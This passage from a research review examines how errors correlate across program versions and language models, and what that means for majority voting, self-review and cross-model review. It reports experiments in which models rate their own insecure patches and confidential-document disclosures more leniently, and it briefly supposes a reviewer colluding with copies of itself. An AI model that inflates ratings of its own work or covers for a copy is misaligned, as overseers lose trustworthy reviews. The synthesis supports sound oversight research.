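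But the same misconception did not always cause the same failures. The cosine fault made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it caused a joint failure on only eight cases. The straight-line fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 were among the 231. The rest of the program affects which inputs expose a misconception. Copies of one model tend to write similar programs, so their failures should overlap more than those of programs written by four students who share a misconception.

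Knight and Leveson also suggested that compilers and tests may catch one-off slips more easily than shared misunderstandings. If so, the faults that remain after testing are more alike than those present before it. An agent that tests its code before asking a copy to review it would then pass on mainly the errors that the copy is least likely to notice.

The result came from one small application. They concluded only that calculations that assume the versions fail independently will overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the technique is useless.

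### The same task given to coding agents

Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents ran 23 models in total, and each combination of agent and model was asked to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Twenty-seven of these programs never failed in the million cases that followed, while the worst failed 10,469 times.

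At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. This is about four times the expected number, down from about ten times in 1986, but the worst program distorts the comparison. It fails so often that its chance coincidences with other programs make up roughly three-quarters of the expected 115. The excess is much clearer among programs in the same language. These failed together on 419 cases, when the numbers expected by chance were 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

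Most of the failures came from two conditions that ask whether three points fit inside a circle. Many programs computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, instead of the minimum enclosing circle, which is the smallest one that contains them. The two differ when the triangle has an obtuse angle. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred on the midpoint of the longest side, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

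Several agents made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages, but none of the 11 Codex programs that entered the experiment failed on any case. A smaller group of failures occurred because the specification doesn't say how to measure an angle. Programs by one Gemini model measured the angle differently from the reference program, which mattered only in borderline cases.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and took each group's majority output. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times. The share that never failed was 56% for single programs and 68% for groups.

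Much of this improvement came from outvoting the worst program, which accounted for more than half of all single-program failures. The groups that still failed did so about 416 times on average, more than the average single program, and no group failed more than 419 times. These numbers are consistent with many programs sharing a fault that affects one large block of inputs. When two members of a group have that fault, their wrong answer wins the vote.

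Ron and colleagues did not directly test whether copies make the same mistakes. They took only one program from each configuration of agent, model and language, so no two programs came from the same model under the same conditions. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 34 of 52 same-agent pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 cross-agent pairs. Same-agent pairs matched more often, as expected, but such a pair may consist of two different models, or of one model writing in two languages.

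### Groups from one model and mixed groups

Nogueira and colleagues came much closer to testing copies. For each of 224 programming-contest problems, each of their twelve models wrote five programs in each of five languages under each of three prompts, or up to 75 programs per problem. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed a basic check. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size.

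Their co-failure score starts from the comparison described earlier, between the number of tests that two programs both fail and the number expected from their separate totals. It then divides the difference by the spread that chance alone would produce. If the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests and share O failures, the score is

Z = (O − F₁F₂/T) / √(F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1))).

A score of zero means that two programs share as many failures as they would if they failed independently, and a negative score means that they tend to fail different tests. Two programs that fail the same three of ten tests score 3.0, because chance would give an average overlap of 0.9 tests with a standard deviation of 0.7, and an overlap of three is 3.0 standard deviations above that average.

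On ordinary tests, the average pair of programs scored 2.04. Pairs written by the same model scored 0.36 higher than pairs written by different models. Pairs written under the same prompt scored only 0.03 higher than pairs written under different prompts, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. This suggests that giving copies different instructions may do little to make them more independent.

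On edge cases the average score rose to 3.39, and the gap between same-model and different-model pairs widened to 0.78. Nogueira and colleagues think that edge cases pose only a few kinds of difficulty, so programs with the same weakness fail them together. In one problem, many programs counted through a range step by step although a direct formula existed, so they worked on small inputs but ran out of time on large ones.

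Part of the rise, though, occurs because the maximum score grows with the number of tests. Two programs with identical failures score √(T − 1) on T tests, so the maximum is 3 with ten tests and about 4.5 with 21. If all ten ordinary tests counted towards the score, the average was about 68% of the maximum on ordinary tests and 77% on edge cases, a much smaller increase than in the raw scores.

To find out what the overlap costs in practice, Nogueira and colleagues simulated majority votes and calculated what they call redundancy effectiveness:

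effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single).

R_single is the average reliability of the individual programs, R_vote is the reliability of their majority vote, and R_independent is the reliability the majority vote would have if the programs failed independently. Suppose three programs are right 80% of the time on average, a vote would raise this to 90% if they failed independently, and the actual vote reaches 83%. The vote gains 3 of the 10 percentage points expected under independence, so its effectiveness is 0.3.

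On this measure, groups of programs from one model achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain, while groups from different models achieved 0.44 of it. In groups of three, each of the twelve models gained more from being combined with other models than from adding more of its own programs. Mixing languages helped less, raising effectiveness from 0.37 to 0.44, and mixing prompts helped least.

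The same-model groups were still more reliable in absolute terms, by two percentage points for groups of three and three points for groups of five, largely because of the basic check. Strong models had more programs left after it, and the number of possible groups grows steeply with the number of programs. A model with 60 surviving programs can form 34,220 groups of three, while one with 20 can form only 1,140. Strong models therefore dominated the same-model groups, while the mixed groups contained more programs by weak models. The higher reliability mostly reflects program quality, so effectiveness better measures what the additional programs contributed.

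The quality of the individual models still matters when choosing a system. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 97%, but GPT-OSS alone reached 98%. The pairing with the least correlated failures, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, had the highest effectiveness, 0.59 for groups of three and 0.69 for groups of five. Groups of five from two weak models did worse than their members did alone, which Eckhardt and Lee's theory allows for when most programs fail on the same inputs.

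Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. Different failures often had the same cause. In one problem, which required tracing connections across a grid, 34 faulty programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most of the programs made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the grid's dimensions, instead of the layout. Eleven of the 34 came from a single model. Counting joint failures can therefore underestimate how many programs share a misconception, as the cosine fault showed in 1986.

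A same-model group could include programs written in different languages, such as Python and Rust, or under different prompts, so its members were not always identical copies. Since a change of language reduced the overlap a little, copies with identical instructions would probably gain even less from voting. Nogueira and colleagues also left out problems that were too hard for most of the programs, on which nearly every copy of a weak model would fail. They did not test the largest models, so it is uncertain how far the figures apply to the strongest systems of 2026.

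### Different models, same wrong answer

Programs that fail the same test can still produce different wrong outputs, and comparing the outputs reveals a failure only when they differ. Multiple-choice questions make it easy to check whether two wrong answers match.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the published answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, the study measured how often both chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. On HELM this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among each question's three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random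 choice. Relative to chance, agreement was therefore higher on Hugging Face.

These percentages don't include how often the second model is wrong. Suppose a reviewer answers each question itself and approves the writer's answer only when it matches its own. If the reviewer is also wrong on 80% of the questions the writer got wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it approves 48% of the writer's wrong answers.

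Random choice is also a low baseline for agreement. Question writers include wrong options that are meant to look right, so two models with nothing in common may still choose the same one. Sometimes the option marked wrong is actually correct. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined the answers of 37 models to a test of more than 12,000 questions and found seven questions on which at least 36 of the models chose the same option marked wrong. In six of the seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. He considers such questions exceptional, but they will be most common among the questions with the highest agreement.

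Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that corrects for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces. An older measure, error consistency, makes a similar correction but records only whether each answer was right, so it treats two different wrong answers as agreement. The new measure, called CAPA, also takes into account which option each model chose and how much probability it gave to every option. It is

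κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement comes from the average probabilities p₁ and p₂ that the models give to the correct option. With k options per question it is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1),

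which assumes that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree.

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and always assign probability 1 to their chosen option, their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. When both are wrong on the same 20% of questions, error consistency is 1 regardless of which wrong options they choose. κ is also 1 if they always choose the same wrong option, but it falls to 0.42 if they always choose different ones.

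Goel and colleagues compared different models, but their formula can also be applied to copies of one model. Although copies share the same weights, their κ depends on how much of the model's error is systematic. Suppose that a model gives 70% probability to the correct option and 10% to each of three wrong ones on every question. Two copies of it have a κ of 0, because their errors are random. A model that is certain of its answer to every question, and correct on 70% of them, has the same accuracy, but two copies of it have a κ of 1.

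Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of leading models become more similar as the models become more capable. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after correcting for whether the models came from the same company. This trend would weaken review by a different model. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programs, where strong models had less in common with other models and weak models resembled one another most.

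The tasks may explain the difference. A weak programmer can fail in a few obvious ways that a strong one avoids, whereas the multiple-choice questions that strong models still get wrong are more likely to have tempting wrong options or faulty answer keys. Until someone tests the same models on both kinds of task, it would be rash to assume that progress makes different developers' models either more or less useful as checks on one another.

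Forecasts show a similar overlap, though it is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. In earlier research, the correlation among human forecasters was typically 0.1 to 0.3. However, when something unlikely happens, all reasonable forecasts are too low, so some correlation would remain even if the three models had nothing in common.

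### When the majority loses to the best model

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* shows that shared errors reduce the benefit of majority voting. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option questions with an average accuracy of 74.6%. Their majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. If fifteen models averaging 74.6% had made errors independently, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

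The vote did much worse than it would have if the models' errors had been independent, but it still beat the average model by almost ten percentage points and did better than eleven of the fifteen. An organisation should use the best model for its work if it knows which one that is. Otherwise, it may do better with a vote than with a model picked at random.

The benchmark paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the models collectively had the knowledge to answer them but that voting did not pick out the right answers. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because if fifteen people guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair, because they referred to documents the models had not been given or to court rulings more recent than their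 training data.

Unlike a vote among different models, a vote among copies has no weaker members to outvote a strong one, and no stronger member to recognise. As the number of copies grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. The Colombian experiment cannot show how good that answer would be, because each model answered each question only once, with random sampling switched off.

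### Repeated answers from one model

Bradley also tested how much one model's answers vary. He asked GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions 1,200 times each, shuffling the options every time. On three of the nine, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, so another copy would have been almost no help. However, he had removed the passages that the questions were about, so the model often had to guess, and nine questions are too few to estimate how common such fixed errors are. The test does show that a model can give the same answer almost every time despite random sampling, even when it has little basis for that answer.

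*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) directly compared copies of one small model with different small models on Fermi estimation, in which the answer is a rough guess at a quantity. Across questions, the errors of two separate answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. The correlation was also higher for the same model on three further datasets, by 0.31 to 0.37. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than unrelated ones.

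By the formula for the effective number of reviewers, averaging any number of estimates from one such model would be worth at most 1.1 independent estimates, and averaging estimates from different models at most 1.7. The gap between these limits is more informative than their exact values because, according to the paper, a few questions with extremely large or small answers inflate its correlations between different models. Those questions may also inflate the correlations between copies.

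| Measurement | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible gain from voting, groups of three (Nogueira and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Share of the possible gain from voting, groups of five (Nogueira and colleagues) | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Similarity in structure of C++ programs, where 1 is identical (Nogueira and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Correlation of errors in rough estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 0.91 | 0.59 |

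In every row, copies are more alike than different models are, but different models are still far from independent. Changing the model therefore removes part of the shared error. In the voting experiment, it raised the realised gain from about a quarter to less than half.

But copies do not always make exactly the same mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal specifications, which are precise logical statements of what a program must do. When two specifications from the same model were both wrong, they meant the same thing only 25% of the time on one set of tasks and 10% on another. Asking for the specifications in two formal languages lowered these rates to 22% and 6%. Comparing the two specifications would therefore have revealed a disagreement in most cases where both were wrong.

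This is the best evidence here in favour of using a second copy. It probably depends on the kind of task, because a formal specification can be wrong in many ways, while a four-option question has only three wrong answers. A false belief like the one behind the insurer's billing program would still lead both copies to the same error.

None of these experiments ran one of the strongest systems of late 2026 many times on the same tasks. Ron and colleagues included recent models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 but used only one program per configuration, and the experiments with repeated runs used smaller or older models. The results for Nogueira and colleagues' strongest models give a hint of what to expect from stronger systems. On edge cases, pairs of GPT-OSS programs scored 1.47 higher on co-failure than pairs that combined a GPT-OSS program with one from another model, a gap nearly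 twice the average. GPT-OSS made fewer errors than the other models, but when one copy made an error, another copy was especially likely to repeat it.

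## Experiments on models judging work they have just produced

The way to get a program reviewed that takes the least computation is to ask the agent that wrote it, in the same conversation, whether the program is right, because the model has already processed that conversation. But the reviewer is then the same instance as the writer, sharing its context as well as its weights, and the context can make it more lenient than a separate copy would be.

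### The same action in different places

To measure this leniency, Khullar and colleagues had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate actions such as writing a code patch (a set of changes to a program) or sending an email. They kept the action the same and varied where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline condition, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn condition, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn condition, the model produced the action and rated it within one reply.

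The researchers also varied the source of the action. Software can insert any text into the model's side of a conversation, so a patch by GPT-5 can appear as if Claude had just written it. This let them compare a model's ratings of its own fresh output with its ratings of examples someone else had supplied.

Two of the tasks involved programming. In the first, the models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, and the projects' own tests determined which patches worked. In the second, the researchers planted comments in the code with instructions to write unsafe code, and kept only the patches that followed them. In other tasks, the models used a computer, for example to deal with scam emails or handle confidential documents in a simulated company.

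### What the reviewer loses

For the SWE-bench patches, Khullar and colleagues report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A reviewer that rates patches at random would have an AUROC of about 0.5, and one that always rates working patches above failing ones would have an AUROC of 1.

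When models rated their own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. For pairs of one working and one failing patch, the ratings put about 1 in 100 in the wrong order in a new conversation, compared with 8 or 11 when the patch appeared as the model's own work. The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones, so the two became harder to tell apart. If every rating had risen by the same amount, the order would not have changed, and a developer could have compensated by requiring a higher score.

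The baseline result also indicates that few of these patches were based on a false belief in the weights, like the rule about century years. The model would have rated such patches highly in a new conversation too.

In one setting with insecure code, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted comment. A fivefold rise could mean from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, so the ratio alone doesn't show how many insecure patches would get through. In some extreme cases from the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 rated the disclosure of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, and 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals in which the model rated its own action as riskier were five to ten times less common.

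Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of code, and found no consistent effect on the bias. The tests were short and did not cover working sessions with many turns, or the summaries that agents make when a conversation becomes too long. The models all date from 2025 or earlier.

### Authorship and position together

On the programming tasks, the bias appeared mainly when a model had written the patch and the patch was in its own turn. The AUROC was 0.99 when a model's own patches were in a user's message, and also when supplied patches were in the model's turn. The paper's main text identifies the reviewer as Claude Sonnet 4, but a caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. Part of the difference between fresh and supplied patches could therefore come from a change of reviewer. A separate comparison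 makes this less likely. Models rated their own patches and one another's, and the inflated ratings were again concentrated on each model's own work.

In computer-use tasks, by contrast, some models rated actions they had not produced as less risky when those actions appeared in their own turn. Recognising an action as its own may strengthen a model's bias, but may not be necessary for it.

Ratings of the same insecure patch in new conversations typically varied by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no one as the author.

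Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that telling models who had made a selection changed how they rated it. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rated sets of story ingredients on a seven-point scale. They scored a set 0.43 points higher when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model", regardless of who had actually made it.

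The two results are similar relative to their scales. A difference of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of a ten-point one. The label "own" also had mixed effects when the models rated research proposals, raising the overall score by 0.2 points out of ten but lowering the feasibility score by 0.1. It is uncertain whether labels have a similar effect on work that a test can check. Since the reviewer rarely needs to know which model wrote the work, the simplest precaution is to leave the author's identity out of the prompt.

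### Why tests on supplied examples overrate a self-reviewer

Developers usually test a reviewer on a fixed, reusable set of good and bad examples with known correct verdicts. If the reviewer will be used to judge work it has just produced, this test omits the condition that triggers much of the bias. The reviewer achieved an AUROC of 0.99 on supplied patches even when they appeared in the model's own turn, so copying the conversation format would not have revealed the problem.

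Suppose the insurer has its agent rate programs from an archive, and the agent gives faulty ones an average of 3 out of 10 and correct ones an average of 9. The insurer decides to accept any program that scores at least 6. If the agent rates its own faulty programs two or three points higher when it has just written them, many will reach the threshold. To detect this, the insurer has to let the agent write programs, ask for ratings in the same conversation, and compare them with the results of real tests.

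This gap is a reason to change the review procedure, but it is weak evidence of intent to collude. A colluding reviewer could also produce it, by reporting bad actions during an evaluation and staying silent when it infers that a copy of itself was responsible. But Khullar and colleagues found the bias in ordinary models that are very unlikely to be scheming, and they think the bias and collusion probably have different causes.

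### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, studied a related failure, in which a model corrects an error in a user's message but leaves the same error alone in its own reply. In one condition, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1 = 3", and the model responded. In the other, the wrong answer stood at the end of the model's own reply, and the model could continue writing. The other errors came from school mathematics problems and harder problems with several steps. Tsui defines the blind spot as

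1 − P(correct final answer | error in the model's reply) / P(correct final answer | same error in the user's message).

Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of errors on trivial questions when they came from the user, but only 42.7% when they appeared in its own reply. Its blind spot on these questions, meaning the relative drop in its correction rate, was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference, since the models could correct the same errors when they came from the user.

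Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because ordinary example conversations contain almost no answers in which the writer notices and corrects a mistake. Training one small model further on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many of which included corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, whose training contains many more examples of correction, had little or no blind spot.

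This seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning did not reliably help, but the two experiments probably measure partly different effects. Tsui did not ask the models to check the answer, so they only had to start a second look. The word "Wait" prompts them to do this, and reasoning models have learned to do it. Khullar and colleagues asked explicitly for a rating, so the second look had already begun when the bias appeared. Tsui also supplied the errors, and in the programming tests supplied work triggered little self-attribution bias. Tsui limits the claim to the role in which the text appears, since the design could not separate a change of role from a change of turn.

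Tsui also found that internal activity in two small models differed depending on whether an error was the user's or in the model's own reply. Shifting a model's activity towards the pattern for a user's error made it correct more of the errors in its own reply. Adding "Wait" hardly produced that shift, so it appears to work in another way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that several earlier methods improved self-correction in practice, but with no formal explanation of why a model should find an error harder to detect in a token it has produced.

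Tsui took errors that small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, so the 64.5% figure does not mean that a new conversation would catch two-thirds of a model's errors. A reviewer might notice some of the remaining errors without being able to correct them, and larger models may do better. But many of these errors probably came from missing knowledge, which putting them in a user's message can't supply.

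### Accepting a correction

Leniency also matters less if someone else has found the fault. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models resist valid corrections to their own writing. Four mid-range models wrote drafts under simple rules, such as using only capital letters. A conventional program identified drafts that broke a rule and confirmed that a proposed edit would fix the problem. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family made the same decision in a new one.

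Across 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3% of the valid edits to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4% of the same edits. The difference of 5.1 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from 12.9 points fewer rejections by the models that wrote the drafts to 2.7 points more, so there was no sign that models defended their own work. However, the other models varied greatly in strictness, rejecting 8.8% of the edits to one model's drafts and 43.6% of the edits to another's, which could hide a small effect of authorship.

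This result is compatible with self-attribution bias. The models saw a concrete edit and only had to judge whether it was an improvement, so they did not have to find the fault themselves. An agent that overlooks its own mistake may still accept the correction when a test or another reviewer reveals the mistake. But Guey and Bougault did not test the strongest models, or revisions of argument or style, which leave more room for disagreement.

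### Self-preference and missing knowledge

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, defined self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over texts by other models or people. The paper also measured self-recognition, a model's ability to identify its own outputs, and found that the two were correlated. It used "self" only to mean the same underlying model and did not assume that a model has any notion of itself. Unlike self-attribution bias, self-preference involves different texts, so a model may prefer its own text simply because that text is better.

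*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with correct answers to separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own answer is better, from harmful self-preference, where it is worse. Much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate. The harmful kind persisted mainly on tasks the judge itself had done badly.

But a judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise another model's wrong solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by reproducing four earlier studies with an added control. They had the judge compare its own wrong or inferior answer with a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question and repeated the comparison. The judge's extra support for its own answer is a version of the excess miss rate.

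On questions it had answered wrongly in a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answer a 62% chance of being the better one. It gave other models' wrong answers a chance of about 43%, so only 19 points were specific to its own work. Across all the experiments, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In the reproduction of the 2024 experiments on news summaries, GPT-4 gave less support to its own inferior summaries than to those of other models. That result depends, however, on GPT-5's judgement of which summaries were inferior.

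The remaining self-preference was substantial for several larger models on general knowledge questions and absent for many models on mathematics. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it in some cases and increased it in others, so the earlier claim that long reasoning reduces harmful self-preference does not hold generally. Most of the apparent self-preference came from difficulty in judging hard questions, and using a more capable reviewer addresses that better than hiding who wrote the answer.

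### What a new conversation removes

Experiments on self-preference normally show the judge the competing texts in a new prompt, so they measure the sources of error that persist when the judge has not seen the original conversation. Missing knowledge persists because it comes from the weights, and a preference for familiar style may persist too.

The evidence on style is mixed. Perplexity, a common measure of familiarity, is low when a model can easily predict a text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs with similar perplexity and still found self-preference among the most predictable ones, clearly in programming but only slightly in health questions. The bias was stronger when the judge identified the output as its own. Perplexity alone therefore does not explain the bias, but recognisable features of the text may contribute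 to it.

In the story experiment by Chae and colleagues, each model chose 20 ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, which removed differences in wording. The choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model half the time, compared with one time in ten by chance. When the selections were unlabelled, the eight judges that used the scale properly showed no overall preference for their own, after corrections for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. This suggests that self-preference depends partly on wording, though the judges may also have failed to recognise their selections. A fresh copy reading ordinary prose or code would still encounter its model's habitual wording.

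Commitment to an earlier answer is different, because the answer is in the context. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, placed a "Yes" or a "No" in a model's own turn and then asked a different question about the same subject. For example, the first question might be whether chess is a sport and the second whether it is physically demanding. In 22 open models, changing the inserted word shifted the answer to the second question. The shift did not always favour the same answer, and in one model a change of instructions largely reversed it. The experiment shows that an earlier answer influences later ones, but it doesn't test whether the model would find an error in the earlier answer.

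A new conversation removes this influence if it leaves out the earlier answer. It also removes the form of self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured, because the work no longer appears in the model's own turn. A fork of the original conversation keeps both effects. A fresh copy also keeps them to some extent if it receives the writer's explanation of why the program is correct, because that explanation can anchor its judgement even in a user's message.

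The reviewer may also need requirements from the original conversation, so the insurer can pass on its contract and the user's instructions without the writer's replies. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes a similar separation, in which the reviewing session isn't told that the same model produced the work. Leaving out the replies keeps the reviewer from anchoring on the writer's first answer, and the shorter context makes the reviewer less likely to overlook material in the middle of a long conversation.

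## Experiments comparing a fresh copy with other reviewers and with tests

A fresh copy has not read the writer's conversation, but it has the same weights. To measure how much the shared weights weaken its review, researchers can give the same faulty work to a fresh copy, another model, a person and a test, and count the errors each misses. Each existing experiment covers only part of this comparison, and several are small.

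### Planted errors and a second model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 short works that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, the same model then planted five errors in each, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function. Song ran each of the ten review conditions three times on every work, for a total of 900 sessions. In four conditions Claude reviewed its own work: in the original session, a second time in that session, in a new session with the original request, and in a new session with only the work. The other six conditions used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the original request.

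A program compared the reported problems with the list of planted errors. Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer reports. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a reviewer reports four problems in a work with five planted errors, and two of the four reports are correct, its precision is 50%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 44%. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so a reviewer cannot score well by flagging everything. Song calculated F1 for each session and then averaged the scores.

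| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, work only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Fresh copy of Claude, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude in the original session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, work only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Fresh copy of Claude, work and request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
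| Claude in the original session, second pass | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The difference between the fresh copy and GPT-5.4 was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. As Song points out, this does not prove the two are equal. With only 30 works, a moderate difference could go unnoticed. Only the second pass in the original session differed significantly from the fresh copy, and it was worse.

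The fresh copy also did not do significantly better than a single review in the original session. This is compatible with the earlier findings on self-attribution bias, because even in that session Song's prompt was designed to present the faulty work in a user's message.

Song audited all 900 records before the analysis and dropped 44. Thirty came from one run of same-session review, in which 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they might not be genuine model output. The other 14 were calls to other models that crashed, timed out or returned unreadable text. Excluding the same-session run changed a conclusion of *Cross-Context Review*, Song's earlier paper on the same Claude sessions. Fresh-session review was not significantly better than a single same-session review (p = 0.26), but it would have been with that run included (p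 = 0.043).

The remaining Claude records also lack raw output, and Song describes them as unverified. The matching program looked for Korean keywords, which may also have put the fresh copy at a disadvantage, because 20 of its 30 reviews in the first run were in English.

### Two reviews by copies, or one of each

Reviewers with similar scores can still find different errors. In the first run, the fresh copy found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4, given the same prompt, found 64, including 35 that the copy had also found. Adding GPT-5.4's review to the copy's therefore raised the total by 29, to 85 (56.7%), while adding a second fresh copy's review raised it by only 8, to 64 (42.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points between these totals was significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0).

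Part of that gap comes from variation between runs, since the fresh copy found only 37 and 29 errors in its other two runs. But mixed pairs found more of the errors across the runs, between 44.7% and 56.7%, compared with between 30.0% and 42.7% for pairs of copies.

The comparison cannot show how much of the mixed pair's better result came from using a different model, because GPT-5.4 also found more errors on its own. A second reviewer that finds more errors will usually add more to the first review, even if it has the same blind spots as a copy.

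The reverse substitution replaced one of two GPT-5.4 reviews with a review by the weaker model. On the 29 works for which no session had failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, and one review by each model found 82. The gain of 4.1 points was not significant, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3. The total should have fallen if only capability mattered, and risen more clearly if variety were the main cause. The result is compatible with either some benefit from variety or none.

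The mixed pair's misses were also correlated. The two reviewers missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses had been independent. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only slightly, from 56.7% to 58.0%.

A different model seemed to help more with some kinds of work than with others. On tutorials, all six cross-model conditions had a higher F1 than all four Claude conditions. On code, the fresh copy scored 40.7%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-5.4 with the same prompt. Song did not test these differences for significance.

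Planted errors are also a limited test of copies. If Claude planted them, it presumably knew they were errors, so a fresh copy had the knowledge to recognise them. The experiment therefore mainly tests how thoroughly a reviewer looks, and hardly tests for shared misconceptions, which a copy should be worst at catching.

### Strict reviewers and false rejections

Song's experiment could not show how often a reviewer rejects correct work, because every work in it contained errors. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured this on a mix of correct solutions and solutions with errors that a model had made unprompted. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model, answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three reviewers judged the same solutions: another instance of the same model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B,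 which can solve almost none of the problems. Each reviewer saw the problem and the last 2,000 characters of the solution, and either accepted the answer or rejected it with a written criticism. After a rejection, the writer revised its answer once.

Tanveer calls the first arrangement self-review. Since the reviewer received only the problem and the solution, it was a fresh-session review by a copy.

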